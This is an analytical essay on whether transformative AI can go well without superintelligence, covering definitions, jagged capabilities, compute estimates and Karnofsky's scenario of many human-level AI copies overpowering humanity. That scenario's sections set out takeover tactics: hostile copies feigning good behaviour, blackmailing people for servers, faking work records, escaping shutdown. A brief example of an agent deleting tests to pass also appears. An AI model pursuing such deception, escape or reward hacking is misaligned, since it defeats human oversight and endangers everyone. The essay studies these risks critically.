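# Can transformative AI go well without superintelligence? Safety problems that arise at human level

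## What transformative AI without superintelligence means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, though discussions of AI risk often conflate the two because a superintelligence would almost certainly transform the world. Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a skilled person can do from a computer, but is better at some tasks and worse at others. If it did most of the intellectual work people now do, at about human quality and for little money, it could remake economies, armies and governments.

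### Where the terms part

The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy wanted a term for the effect of AI on the world that left aside how closely a machine resembles a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by comparison with the two revolutions and then gave a more detailed test. AI passes the test if it meets any one of these conditions:

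- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It drives the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

None of these requires superintelligence, and a narrow system would be enough for the last. A secret police was once limited by the number of people it had to read messages. Software that reads every message sent in a country would remove that limit, and it needs neither scientific creativity nor wisdom. Karnofsky wanted the definition to include such cases because their risks and benefits may differ from those of superintelligence, and because they add to the ways AI could transform the world.

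Writers have since used the term more loosely. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some apply it to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others to something more drastic. Karnofsky uses it in the more drastic sense. AI that matters about as much as the smartphone would not be transformative.

The bar for superintelligence is much higher. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required superiority in practically every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The exclusion matters for AI because developers can run many copies of one model at once. A million human-level copies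 on a firm's servers look more like a company than like Bostrom's superintelligence.

The line is not perfectly sharp, since Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might consist of networked computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, draws it by performance. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. A workforce of copies that achieves only as much as a large corporation falls short of that standard.

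Falling cost alone could make such a workforce transformative. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and a little under $1,000 in ten. They call the outcome "cognitive industrialization", in which whatever AI can do now becomes a commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. They caution that in contests such as cyber-defence, both sides spend more as prices fall, so cheap access to older abilities may not be enough.

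### Why "human level" is not one point

Authors use "human level" to mean different things. Karnofsky's later Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, uses it for the ability to do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Genewein and colleagues mean the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they place a system with expert ability across the board between human level and superintelligence. The gap between median and expert ability is large. For example, most adults cannot read a circuit diagram, let alone design a chip.

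*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and not a mathematical property. People differ by education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. This seems right, but it weakens the concept less than it first appears to, because an employer can decide whether software can replace an accountant without a formal definition of generality.

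A more practical difficulty is that AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. For each task, they calculate a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations by which the model's score is above or below the human average. They cap each z-score (at 3, for example) so that one extreme score doesn't dominate the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped scores across tasks. A model whose ability relative to people is the same on every task has an index of zero.

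They worked the method through for two Google models:

| Model | Competition maths (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near the top 3 percent of experts in maths and near the bottom 16 percent of people on the visual task. On average, it was slightly better than people, but that describes neither result. These numbers do little more than illustrate the method, because two tasks are far too few to characterise a model and only the maths baseline consists of experts. A particular weakness can also disappear quickly, as the visual score rose above the human average one model generation later.

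The unevenness has persisted in much stronger systems. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Alpöge's account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof came as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, with no paper to explain it.

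A month earlier OpenAI had released results from a model it had set to work on about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count results on 372 of them, each of which took an average of roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6 percent of all the problems posed. Any one of those solutions would make a good year for a mathematician. But the model produced no results on most of the list, even though the problems were all in the same field and it worked on them under the same conditions.

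Another odd gap is in knowing when to persist and when to change approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in the theory of networks that had been open for more than fifty years. According to Howlett's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026), the researchers had to tell the model not to give up. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes the opposite fault in Claude Code, an agent that writes software. The agent kept failing at a chess-endgame task without changing its approach, although it had already imported a chess library that could have checked its positions. *Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the capacity to notice that one is failing and try something else. In both cases the model had the skill but needed a person to manage its work.

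Software shows the same spread. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report from early that same year still listed counting objects and reasoning about physical space among the things general-purpose systems get wrong.

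The word "unaided" is the main obstacle to saying that AI meets Karnofsky's first condition. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported after the November results that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. They also still have to interpret the AI's output.

Uneven systems can still be dangerous. Morris and colleagues think that AI that is very strong at some skills could transform society long before it reaches human level on every skill, provided its weakest abilities are not too weak. They give the example of a sudden jump in AI's ability to find software flaws, which could expose power grids or banks before defences catch up. But unevenness may also reduce some dangers. A specialist that cannot carry out a long plan across many domains still depends on people, and Morris and colleagues suggest that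 it poses less risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They also expect uneven systems to complement human workers and more even ones to replace them quickly. These are hypotheses, and nobody has yet linked a jaggedness score to real accidents or layoffs.

### Prepotent AI

If "human level" is blurred, it works poorly as a warning threshold. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed a different threshold, "prepotent AI". An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if the people then living could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. A technology can still be prepotent if people can partly steer the change.

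The first half of the definition roughly matches transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot undo. The "technology" may be many separate programs with different owners. It may also become prepotent after deployment, without a new launch.

Critch and Krueger did not start from superintelligence because an AI technology does not need every competence in Bostrom's definition to endanger human survival. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also relies on AI systems behaving roughly like rational agents with goals, which Critch and Krueger preferred not to assume. They instead looked for the smallest sets of abilities that might be enough to endanger human survival, and suggested three.

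One is replication speed. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. Another is social acumen, the ability to persuade nations to cede control of their resources. The last is technological autonomy, which they define as outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers. This supports their argument least, because such a system would be close to superintelligence, at least in science. Replication and persuasion support it better, though the virus analogy shows only that such a threat is possible in principle. Whether AI systems could spread faster than people could shut off the machines is an empirical question.

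They also argue that an arbitrary prepotent system would probably be fatal. People, unlike machines, need a narrow range of air, temperature, water and food. An arbitrary planet would kill us for the same reason. But developers do not pick systems at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much collective effort goes into safety. The more useful lesson is that a transformative technology leaves room for mistakes if people can still halt it.

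### Two readings of the question

"Without superintelligence" can describe a permanent condition or a period of time.

If the absence of superintelligence is permanent, AI reaches roughly human level and never goes much further. Genewein and colleagues list possible technical causes, including a shortage of good training data, costs that outgrow the returns, research that gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and the possibility that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* adds that on complex, open-ended problems, the number of possibilities may grow so fast that extra intelligence helps little, and that people may already be near that limit. Accidents, misuse or public anger might also lead governments to cap what AI systems can do.

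Genewein and colleagues doubt that technical limits would hold AI near human level. They argue that even if individual systems stalled there, developers could run more copies, run them faster, and organise them into groups far more capable than any member. A technical ceiling would therefore have to limit groups as well. A deliberate cap is vulnerable to economic pressure and rivalry between states, and it becomes easier to break each time computing gets cheaper.

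On the other reading, superintelligence does arrive, and the subject is the period before it. Second Thoughts expects that period to be messy and to last years if not decades, with AI only modestly ahead of people for much of it. Others expect it to be far shorter.

The standard for going well depends on whether the absence of superintelligence is permanent or temporary. If it is permanent, institutions must cope indefinitely with cheap artificial labour, and even a slow loss of human influence could eventually become complete. If it is temporary, institutions don't have to hold up for as long, but people must prepare for what follows by keeping enough control and learning enough about how to make AI safe. A society could meet one standard and fail the other. For example, it could prosper for ten years without learning to check the work of stronger systems, and then be unprepared when they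 arrive.

### What "going well" covers

At a minimum, going well means avoiding catastrophe. Critch and Krueger limit the risks they consider to human extinction, partly because it is concrete and partly because nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. But survival is a low bar, and most writers in this debate also want people to keep real influence over their future, which rules out a comfortable world that nobody can redirect. The gains should also be widely shared. Critch and Krueger tie the hope of a permanent improvement in human welfare to fair distribution "to all of humanity".

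Some authors also consider how the AI systems themselves fare. If some of these systems can be harmed, a world that runs on their labour and mistreats them has not gone well. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky allows that AI systems may deserve rights and would welcome a way of coexisting that respected them. He does not think this would come about if AI systems defeated humanity; he would expect a world run on whatever goals they happened to have. Treating AI systems well can also conflict with preventing catastrophe, since systems with interests of their own may have reason to object to the close control that guards against it.

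### Three kinds of failure, and the main views

A security failure gives AI abilities to people who should not have them, or leaves others defenceless against those abilities. For example, thieves could copy a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and use the model to break into an electricity network.

A failure of government occurs when laws and institutions do not restrain the people who build or command AI. For example, two companies would each prefer to test their new systems for six more months, but both release them now because neither trusts the other to wait.

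Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. It fails, for example, when a programming agent is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

One kind often leads to another. The companies that cut their testing short are also the ones most likely to miss a misaligned system.

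Views differ on which failures to fear and how much. Some hold that many cheap copies of a human-level AI could overpower humanity by numbers alone if they turned against people together. Others see misuse as the main danger, because capable AI gives too many people the skills to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Still others fear that a small group with obedient AI workers could seize power, because it would no longer need the soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. Theorists of gradual disempowerment argue that people could gradually lose influence without any seizure of power, as institutions stop depending on human work. Sceptics of all these accounts regard AI as a normal technology that societies can manage much as they managed earlier ones. Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development answer that the human-level period will be too short for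 societies to adjust in this way. Some researchers want to use human-level AI for safety work or stop development at that level.

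## The view that many cheap human-level AIs could overpower humanity

A takeover happens when AI systems, or people using them, gain power that the rest of humanity cannot take back. In earlier accounts of how this might happen, a single superintelligent system outwits everybody, invents new weapons, and wins before people understand what is going on. Karnofsky argued in a 2022 Cold Takes essay that even AI systems with ordinary human abilities could defeat humanity through their numbers and resources, if there were enough of them and they acted together.

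Karnofsky supposes that, for some reason, people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he works out what would follow. Whether real systems have any such tendency is a separate question. He finds this conditional conclusion worrying enough by itself, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation even if they tried.

### From one trained system to a hostile population

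Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. A company that trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky estimates that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

If each copy has the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader, together they can earn enough to buy or rent a lot of hardware to run more copies. They can also look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they already have. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. This doesn't require any copy to become smarter than a person.

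At this stage, people are still helping the copies because they are profitable. Hostile copies would mostly behave well and wait, just as people planning a revolt avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. But people could still shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, so the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference.

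He suggests several ways the copies could get a headquarters. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers and land in their own names. They could exploit security holes to fake their work records, so that a company believes its AI systems are working on its projects. They might strike a deal with a government, or defend a piece of territory with drones they already operate. From a headquarters, they could develop weapons, help build robots with hidden back doors, or break into enough computer systems to disable everyone else's equipment.

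Karnofsky thinks cautious deployment would not remove the danger. Even if people ran only a few human-level systems, the world's other computers would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single escaped system could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and grow from there. To an outsider, it might look like a group of people renting computers to trade shares.

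### The arithmetic

The figure of several hundred million comes from a simple division:

copies that can run for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report known as "biological anchors", in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing transformative AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

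- one copy uses 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 3.15 × 10^21 FLOP a year;
- 10^30 ÷ (3.15 × 10^21) ≈ 317 million copies.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also work longer hours than people. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes up about 40, so 317 million copies working at human speed without a break would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time workers.

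Both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in the central estimate of Cotra's report. With the central estimate, the same training run would yield only 32 million copies. But his figure for training compute is also low by the report's standards, because he wanted to describe a world in which transformative AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He notes that the report's central assumptions for both inputs would produce more copies than his do.

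### What real hardware could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead estimated how many digital workers the hardware of an actual company, OpenAI, could support. A digital worker is enough running AI to do as much work as one full-time person on the tasks AI can do.

The calculation begins with tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s for running its models, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage was 20 trillion. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day at about 4,000 tokens each, and business customers added perhaps a quarter more. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

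It then divided by the number of tokens a human worker "processes" in a day, which it estimated in two ways:

| Method | Tokens per worker per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed: 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens that GPT-5 needs to do eight hours of human software work | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The thinking-speed method treats a GPT-5 token as equivalent to a token of human thought. The other method relies on tests by METR, an organisation that times people and AI systems on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, partly because nobody knows how much human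 thought a token corresponds to. The ratio also varies by task, since GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person's thinking time would suggest.

Older estimates divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. OpenAI's chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a day for its users. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, that is enough for about 100,000 brains, or roughly a seventieth of Epoch AI's median. (Epoch AI's post describes the gap as 500-fold, which does not match its own figures.) The older method gives a lower number because a language model needs much less computing per word than a brain is assumed to use. To produce text at the pace of human thought, about eight tokens a second, GPT-5 would need at most 5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a two-hundredth of the figure assumed for a brain.

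Karnofsky's method also gives a modest number of copies for OpenAI. At 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy, its hardware in 2025 could have run about 1.2 million. His figure of hundreds of millions therefore depends on how much hardware he expected a developer to have in the 2030s. OpenAI's chips for running models would have needed about 270 years to do the 10^30 operations in his training run. However, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If OpenAI's hardware grew at that rate, in under five years it would be 270 times larger and could do the same training run in about a year.

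A newer estimate for the whole world is already in Karnofsky's range. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projected 2025 through 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production of AI chips, and calculated how many agents the resulting chips could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the best models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

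These agents would belong to more than one company, however. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their share stayed the same, the three companies could together run 7 to 51 million agents.

Li and Bye also count hours of work without measuring its quality. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees. Karnofsky's argument depends on AI copies that can do the whole job of a capable person, including the parts that present systems fail at.

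Even fully capable copies might not be enough to overpower humanity. *Counting AGIs* compares adding 100 million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, to nearly doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. That would transform the world economy. But the United States already has a workforce that large, as well as land, factories and an army, and it could not defeat the rest of the world combined. At this scale, the argument depends less on the number of copies than on whether they have abilities that 100 million Americans lack.

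Whether the hardware would be idle is also uncertain. Karnofsky pictures a company with a huge stock of computers and nothing left to train, but *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, each unauthorised copy will displace work that somebody is paying for and may notice is missing. Li and Bye think a glut of agents is also possible, because the chips on order imply faster revenue growth than AI companies have achieved so far. On Karnofsky's view, a glut would be more dangerous because it would leave many idle computers that could run unauthorised copies.

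### How falling prices change the numbers

The price of AI work is falling quickly, but estimates differ on how quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

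Both measure the price of reaching a fixed score on a test. Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could do this for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents, a much steeper fall than the average. Gundlach and colleagues used a different set of tests, which included software engineering, and their data end earlier.

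Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the models became larger and reasoned at greater length. The first human-level system might therefore cost more than the people it could replace, and its owner might run few copies. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to do one person's work. If the price then fell 5-fold a year, the same work would cost $8,000 a year after two years. If it fell 13-fold a year, the work would cost about $1,200.

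A lower price does not always mean that the same chips can run more copies, because some of the fall comes from competition, which reduces the customer's bill without making a chip do any more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimates that cheaper hardware lowers prices about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms lower them about 3-fold. Only better algorithms let a given set of chips run more copies at the same level of ability, and the estimate for algorithms is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from about 1.5-fold to nearly 7-fold on the science exam.

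If the stock of chips also keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the number of copies the world could run at a fixed level of ability would grow about tenfold a year. A developer with enough hardware for 100,000 human-level copies could have enough for a million a year later and ten million the year after that. This is very fast by the standards of governments, but slower than several hundred million copies appearing on the day training ends. People would have a year or two of experience with a smaller population, unless the copies' own AI research shortened that time.

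### Why no person has taken over the world

Many people have wanted to rule the world, and none has succeeded. In *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, Altair lists the obstacles that stopped them and asks whether each would also stop software that plans about as well as a person. The AI in this comparison consistently pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips.

| Obstacle | For a person | For a human-level AI |
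|---|---|---|
| Motive | Most people do not want to rule the world | Absent by assumption |
| Effort | Constant ambition is exhausting | Probably absent, unless designers build something like it in |
| Risk | Failure can mean prison, death or ruin | Present: if success is unlikely, making paperclips in one factory may be the better plan |
| Skill and resources | Even very able people get no further than running a company or a country | Present, depending on how much of the outside world the AI can reach |
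| Fragility | Anyone can die in an accident | Deleting a file is easier than killing a person, but an AI that can copy itself is much harder to destroy |
| Self-improvement | People cannot inspect, edit or back up their brains | Weaker, since the AI can experiment on copies, though at first no faster than human engineers |
| Competition | Rivals seize most opportunities and join forces against anyone too far ahead | Present, especially if many similar AI systems exist |
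| Bargains | People agree to share power because fighting is risky | Unclear: an AI that proposed a bargain would reveal that it had considered a takeover |

The obstacles AIs would avoid come mostly from human bodies and temperaments. They would still face competition and scarce resources. An AI that starts an online business would not obviously earn more than anyone else who starts one, particularly if other AI systems had started similar businesses earlier. This is a problem for Karnofsky's argument that the copies would quickly grow rich.

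Altair also points out that a human-level AI could not survive for long if it killed everyone, because somebody has to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives. It would first need to build machines that could do this work, and people might well notice. Altair still concludes that such an AI would be dangerous, because individual people can be dangerous and software has advantages over them. But it would probably think of taking over the world long before the attempt was worth making, and Altair suggests that people might be able to make use of this.

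One reader of Altair's post thought luck was the main obstacle to taking power. A would-be ruler might face a thousand hazards, each with a 1 percent chance of ending the attempt. The chance of getting past all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a thousand AI systems each tried once, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 4 percent. With 100,000 systems, it is about 99 percent. Large numbers could therefore matter even if no single system is impressive. But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They would not be, because people would learn from the first failures and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

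### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky's copies are dangerous only if they cooperate, and Udell gives a reason to expect this in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*. He imagines a colony of "ems", which are human minds running as software, all copied from one person. Since they would all have the same values, they might be extraordinarily good at coordinating. They could also test risky improvements on some of the copies and run many fast laboratories in parallel. Udell guesses that human-level AI systems in this position could kill everyone before they became superintelligent, provided they seized their servers and enough computing power to run many copies. Running those copies might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor.

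But copies of a model can have the same values and still have different aims. Two copies that both want the world to contain more paperclips can cooperate fully, while two that each want their own task to get a high score are rivals. Training that rewards each copy for its own results could make it value its own score in this way. Udell's argument also requires the copies to know that they share an aim and to discuss it without their owners noticing.

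Even AIs that share the same aims would have to coordinate their work. An organisation has to divide a job into pieces, get them done in the right order, and fit the results together. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the need for this coordination could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers. Copies of an AI may be quicker than people at organising themselves.

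A reader of Udell's post objected that a vast number of fast, perfectly coordinated minds is "literally a superintelligence", so the argument is no longer about human-level AI. The objection has some merit, because a few hundred million copies acting as one would easily meet the Google DeepMind definition of superintelligence described earlier. But calling the group superintelligent does not make it less dangerous, and the danger could still come from models that are not individually superintelligent. A law that banned any model smarter than the best human experts would therefore permit all of Karnofsky's copies.

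The same reader doubted that the AIs would be fast, since the first human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person for decades. That now looks unlikely, because Li and Bye note that agents can already work much faster than people, though the quality varies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that a leading company would be able to run about a million copies at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Those copies are superintelligent, so they don't fit Karnofsky's case, but speed would help human-level copies too. A mind running fifty times faster than a person's gets through a year of thinking in about a week, even on a job whose steps must be done in order, where adding workers would not save time.

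### Rival AI systems

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky does not think we can rely on the many companies and governments that will have capable AI to keep each other in check. If AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to join forces, the danger depends on their total number and resources compared with ours. He does accept that such checks answer the worry in many stories about new weapons.

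This reply assumes the point in dispute. AI systems with goals that differ from ours may also have goals that differ from each other's, in which case some of them could gain by exposing a plot. A bank's AI system would gain little by helping a rival firm's system seize the world if it expects nothing in return. AI computing is spread widely among companies, so a conspiracy within one model family would start with a minority of the world's AI copies.

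The balance could still fail. Developers train their systems by similar methods on similar data, so systems from different companies may go wrong in similar ways. Systems with different goals might also agree to divide what they win, as human conspirators do. And people can use one AI system to watch another only if they can tell which is honest. The balance therefore lowers the risk most when developers vary their methods and check each system with one from a different source. It offers little protection if everyone runs copies of the same two or three models.

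### Shutting down the servers

AI systems need chips and electricity, which people control. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AI copies to overcome this obstacle. Their headquarters would officially belong to humans, and would perhaps be underground or spread over many sites. Once the AIs had weapons and human allies, governments would hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

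Epoch AI's figures from 2025 imply about 15 digital workers per H100 chip, so a headquarters for a million of them would need about 70,000 chips. Epoch AI prices AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so these would cost around a billion dollars or more. A data centre that large would be hard to build unnoticed. However, the range around the estimate is very wide, and if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the same population would need fewer than 3,000 chips after three years. AIs that rented computers or faked work records would not need to build a data centre. The off switch is therefore most useful early on, while copies need a lot of conspicuous hardware, and it works only if somebody knows which machines to turn off.

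Even with a way to shut the AIs down, people would have to decide to use it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing or exploiting security holes, but he doubts they would be enough. People go from peace to civil war quickly once they see a chance of success, and AI systems might do the same. By then hospitals, banks and armies could depend on the AI copies. Turning them all off would itself do great damage, so a government that had seen one ambiguous incident might reasonably leave them running.

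### States and large organisations

Governments would probably intervene if a company assembled a workforce of several hundred million AIs. The cost of the training run alone would attract their attention. At 2021 prices, about $1 for 10^17 FLOP, it would have cost $10 trillion. Even if hardware improved 1.3-fold a year until 2036, it would still cost around $200 billion. A rival state might also see another country's lead in human-level AI as a threat to its existence, and respond with theft, sabotage or a rushed programme of its own.

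State involvement could make a takeover harder, since security services would watch the developers and restrict what AI systems could reach. But it could also create the conditions that Karnofsky worries about. A government that feared attack might move its AI systems to fortified sites with their own power supply and a small, isolated staff, and put them to work on weapons. It would then have built something close to an AI headquarters for its own reasons. The second country to reach human-level AI would also have little time for safety work because of competition.

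The physical world would also slow the copies down. Software can reach customers in weeks, but a new drug needs trials, and a new machine needs parts, a factory and often a licence. A hundred million extra researchers would not shorten a two-year trial to a month. Copies could still raise money by promising future products, or earn it from software and trading. Much of the wealth in Karnofsky's account would have to come from those two fields, where AI systems would also compete hardest with each other.

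Large organisations give a more basic reason to doubt this view. Companies and governments already do things that no individual can, they seek power, and their goals only partly match the public's. They do a lot of harm, but people have mostly been able to restrain them. If human-level ability in large numbers were enough to overpower humanity, we might expect some company to have come close, but none has.

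The usual answer is that companies consist of people, who have interests and consciences of their own. Employees resign, leak documents, refuse orders and take bribes from competitors, and a large conspiracy among them rarely stays secret. Copies of one AI model might have none of these weaknesses. This is a good answer, but it means that population size matters less than Karnofsky's arithmetic suggests. A hundred million copies that quarrel and inform on each other would be something like a very productive country. An organisation of copies that never did so would be unprecedented, even if it were much smaller.

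Employees also have rights that AI systems lack, such as the rights to receive wages, own property and sign contracts. The proceeds of an AI system's work go to its owner, so to build up resources of its own, the system has to steal them, hide them or find a person to hold them for it. How easily it could do so depends on how good the world's computer security is and how readily people will help.

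## The view that the main danger is dangerous skills in too many hands

Unlike Karnofsky's scenario, misuse does not require AI systems that turn against people. A model that does what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to kill many people, and better alignment with that user makes it more dangerous.

Few people today can shut down a national power grid or make a virus that would start a pandemic, because either takes years of training and usually a team. Few of those people want to, so such attacks are rare. Cheap AI with expert skills would give anyone the equivalent of a team of hackers or virologists for the price of the computing. The only remaining limit would be how few people want to do such harm, which is weak protection in a population of eight billion. This danger doesn't require superintelligence, because some human experts can already do these things and a model would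 only have to match them.

The argument assumes that would-be attackers mainly lack skill. They also need materials, equipment and patience, and they have to avoid the police. AI can help with planning and troubleshooting, but it cannot do the physical lab work for an amateur. Experiments are needed to find out how much it helps in practice.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) generalises the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

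Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep this method secret for long, because physicists elsewhere would rediscover it. Governments also could not rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. He expects that many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

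Stated more exactly, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

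- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

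Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for the apocalyptic residual | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
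| 0 | People agree to use a technology whose risk they have overlooked | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The spread of expert AI would be a Type 1 vulnerability. An attack that does more damage can make the world vulnerable even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same people could in that time make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A modest gain in biological skill could therefore matter more than a large gain in most other fields.

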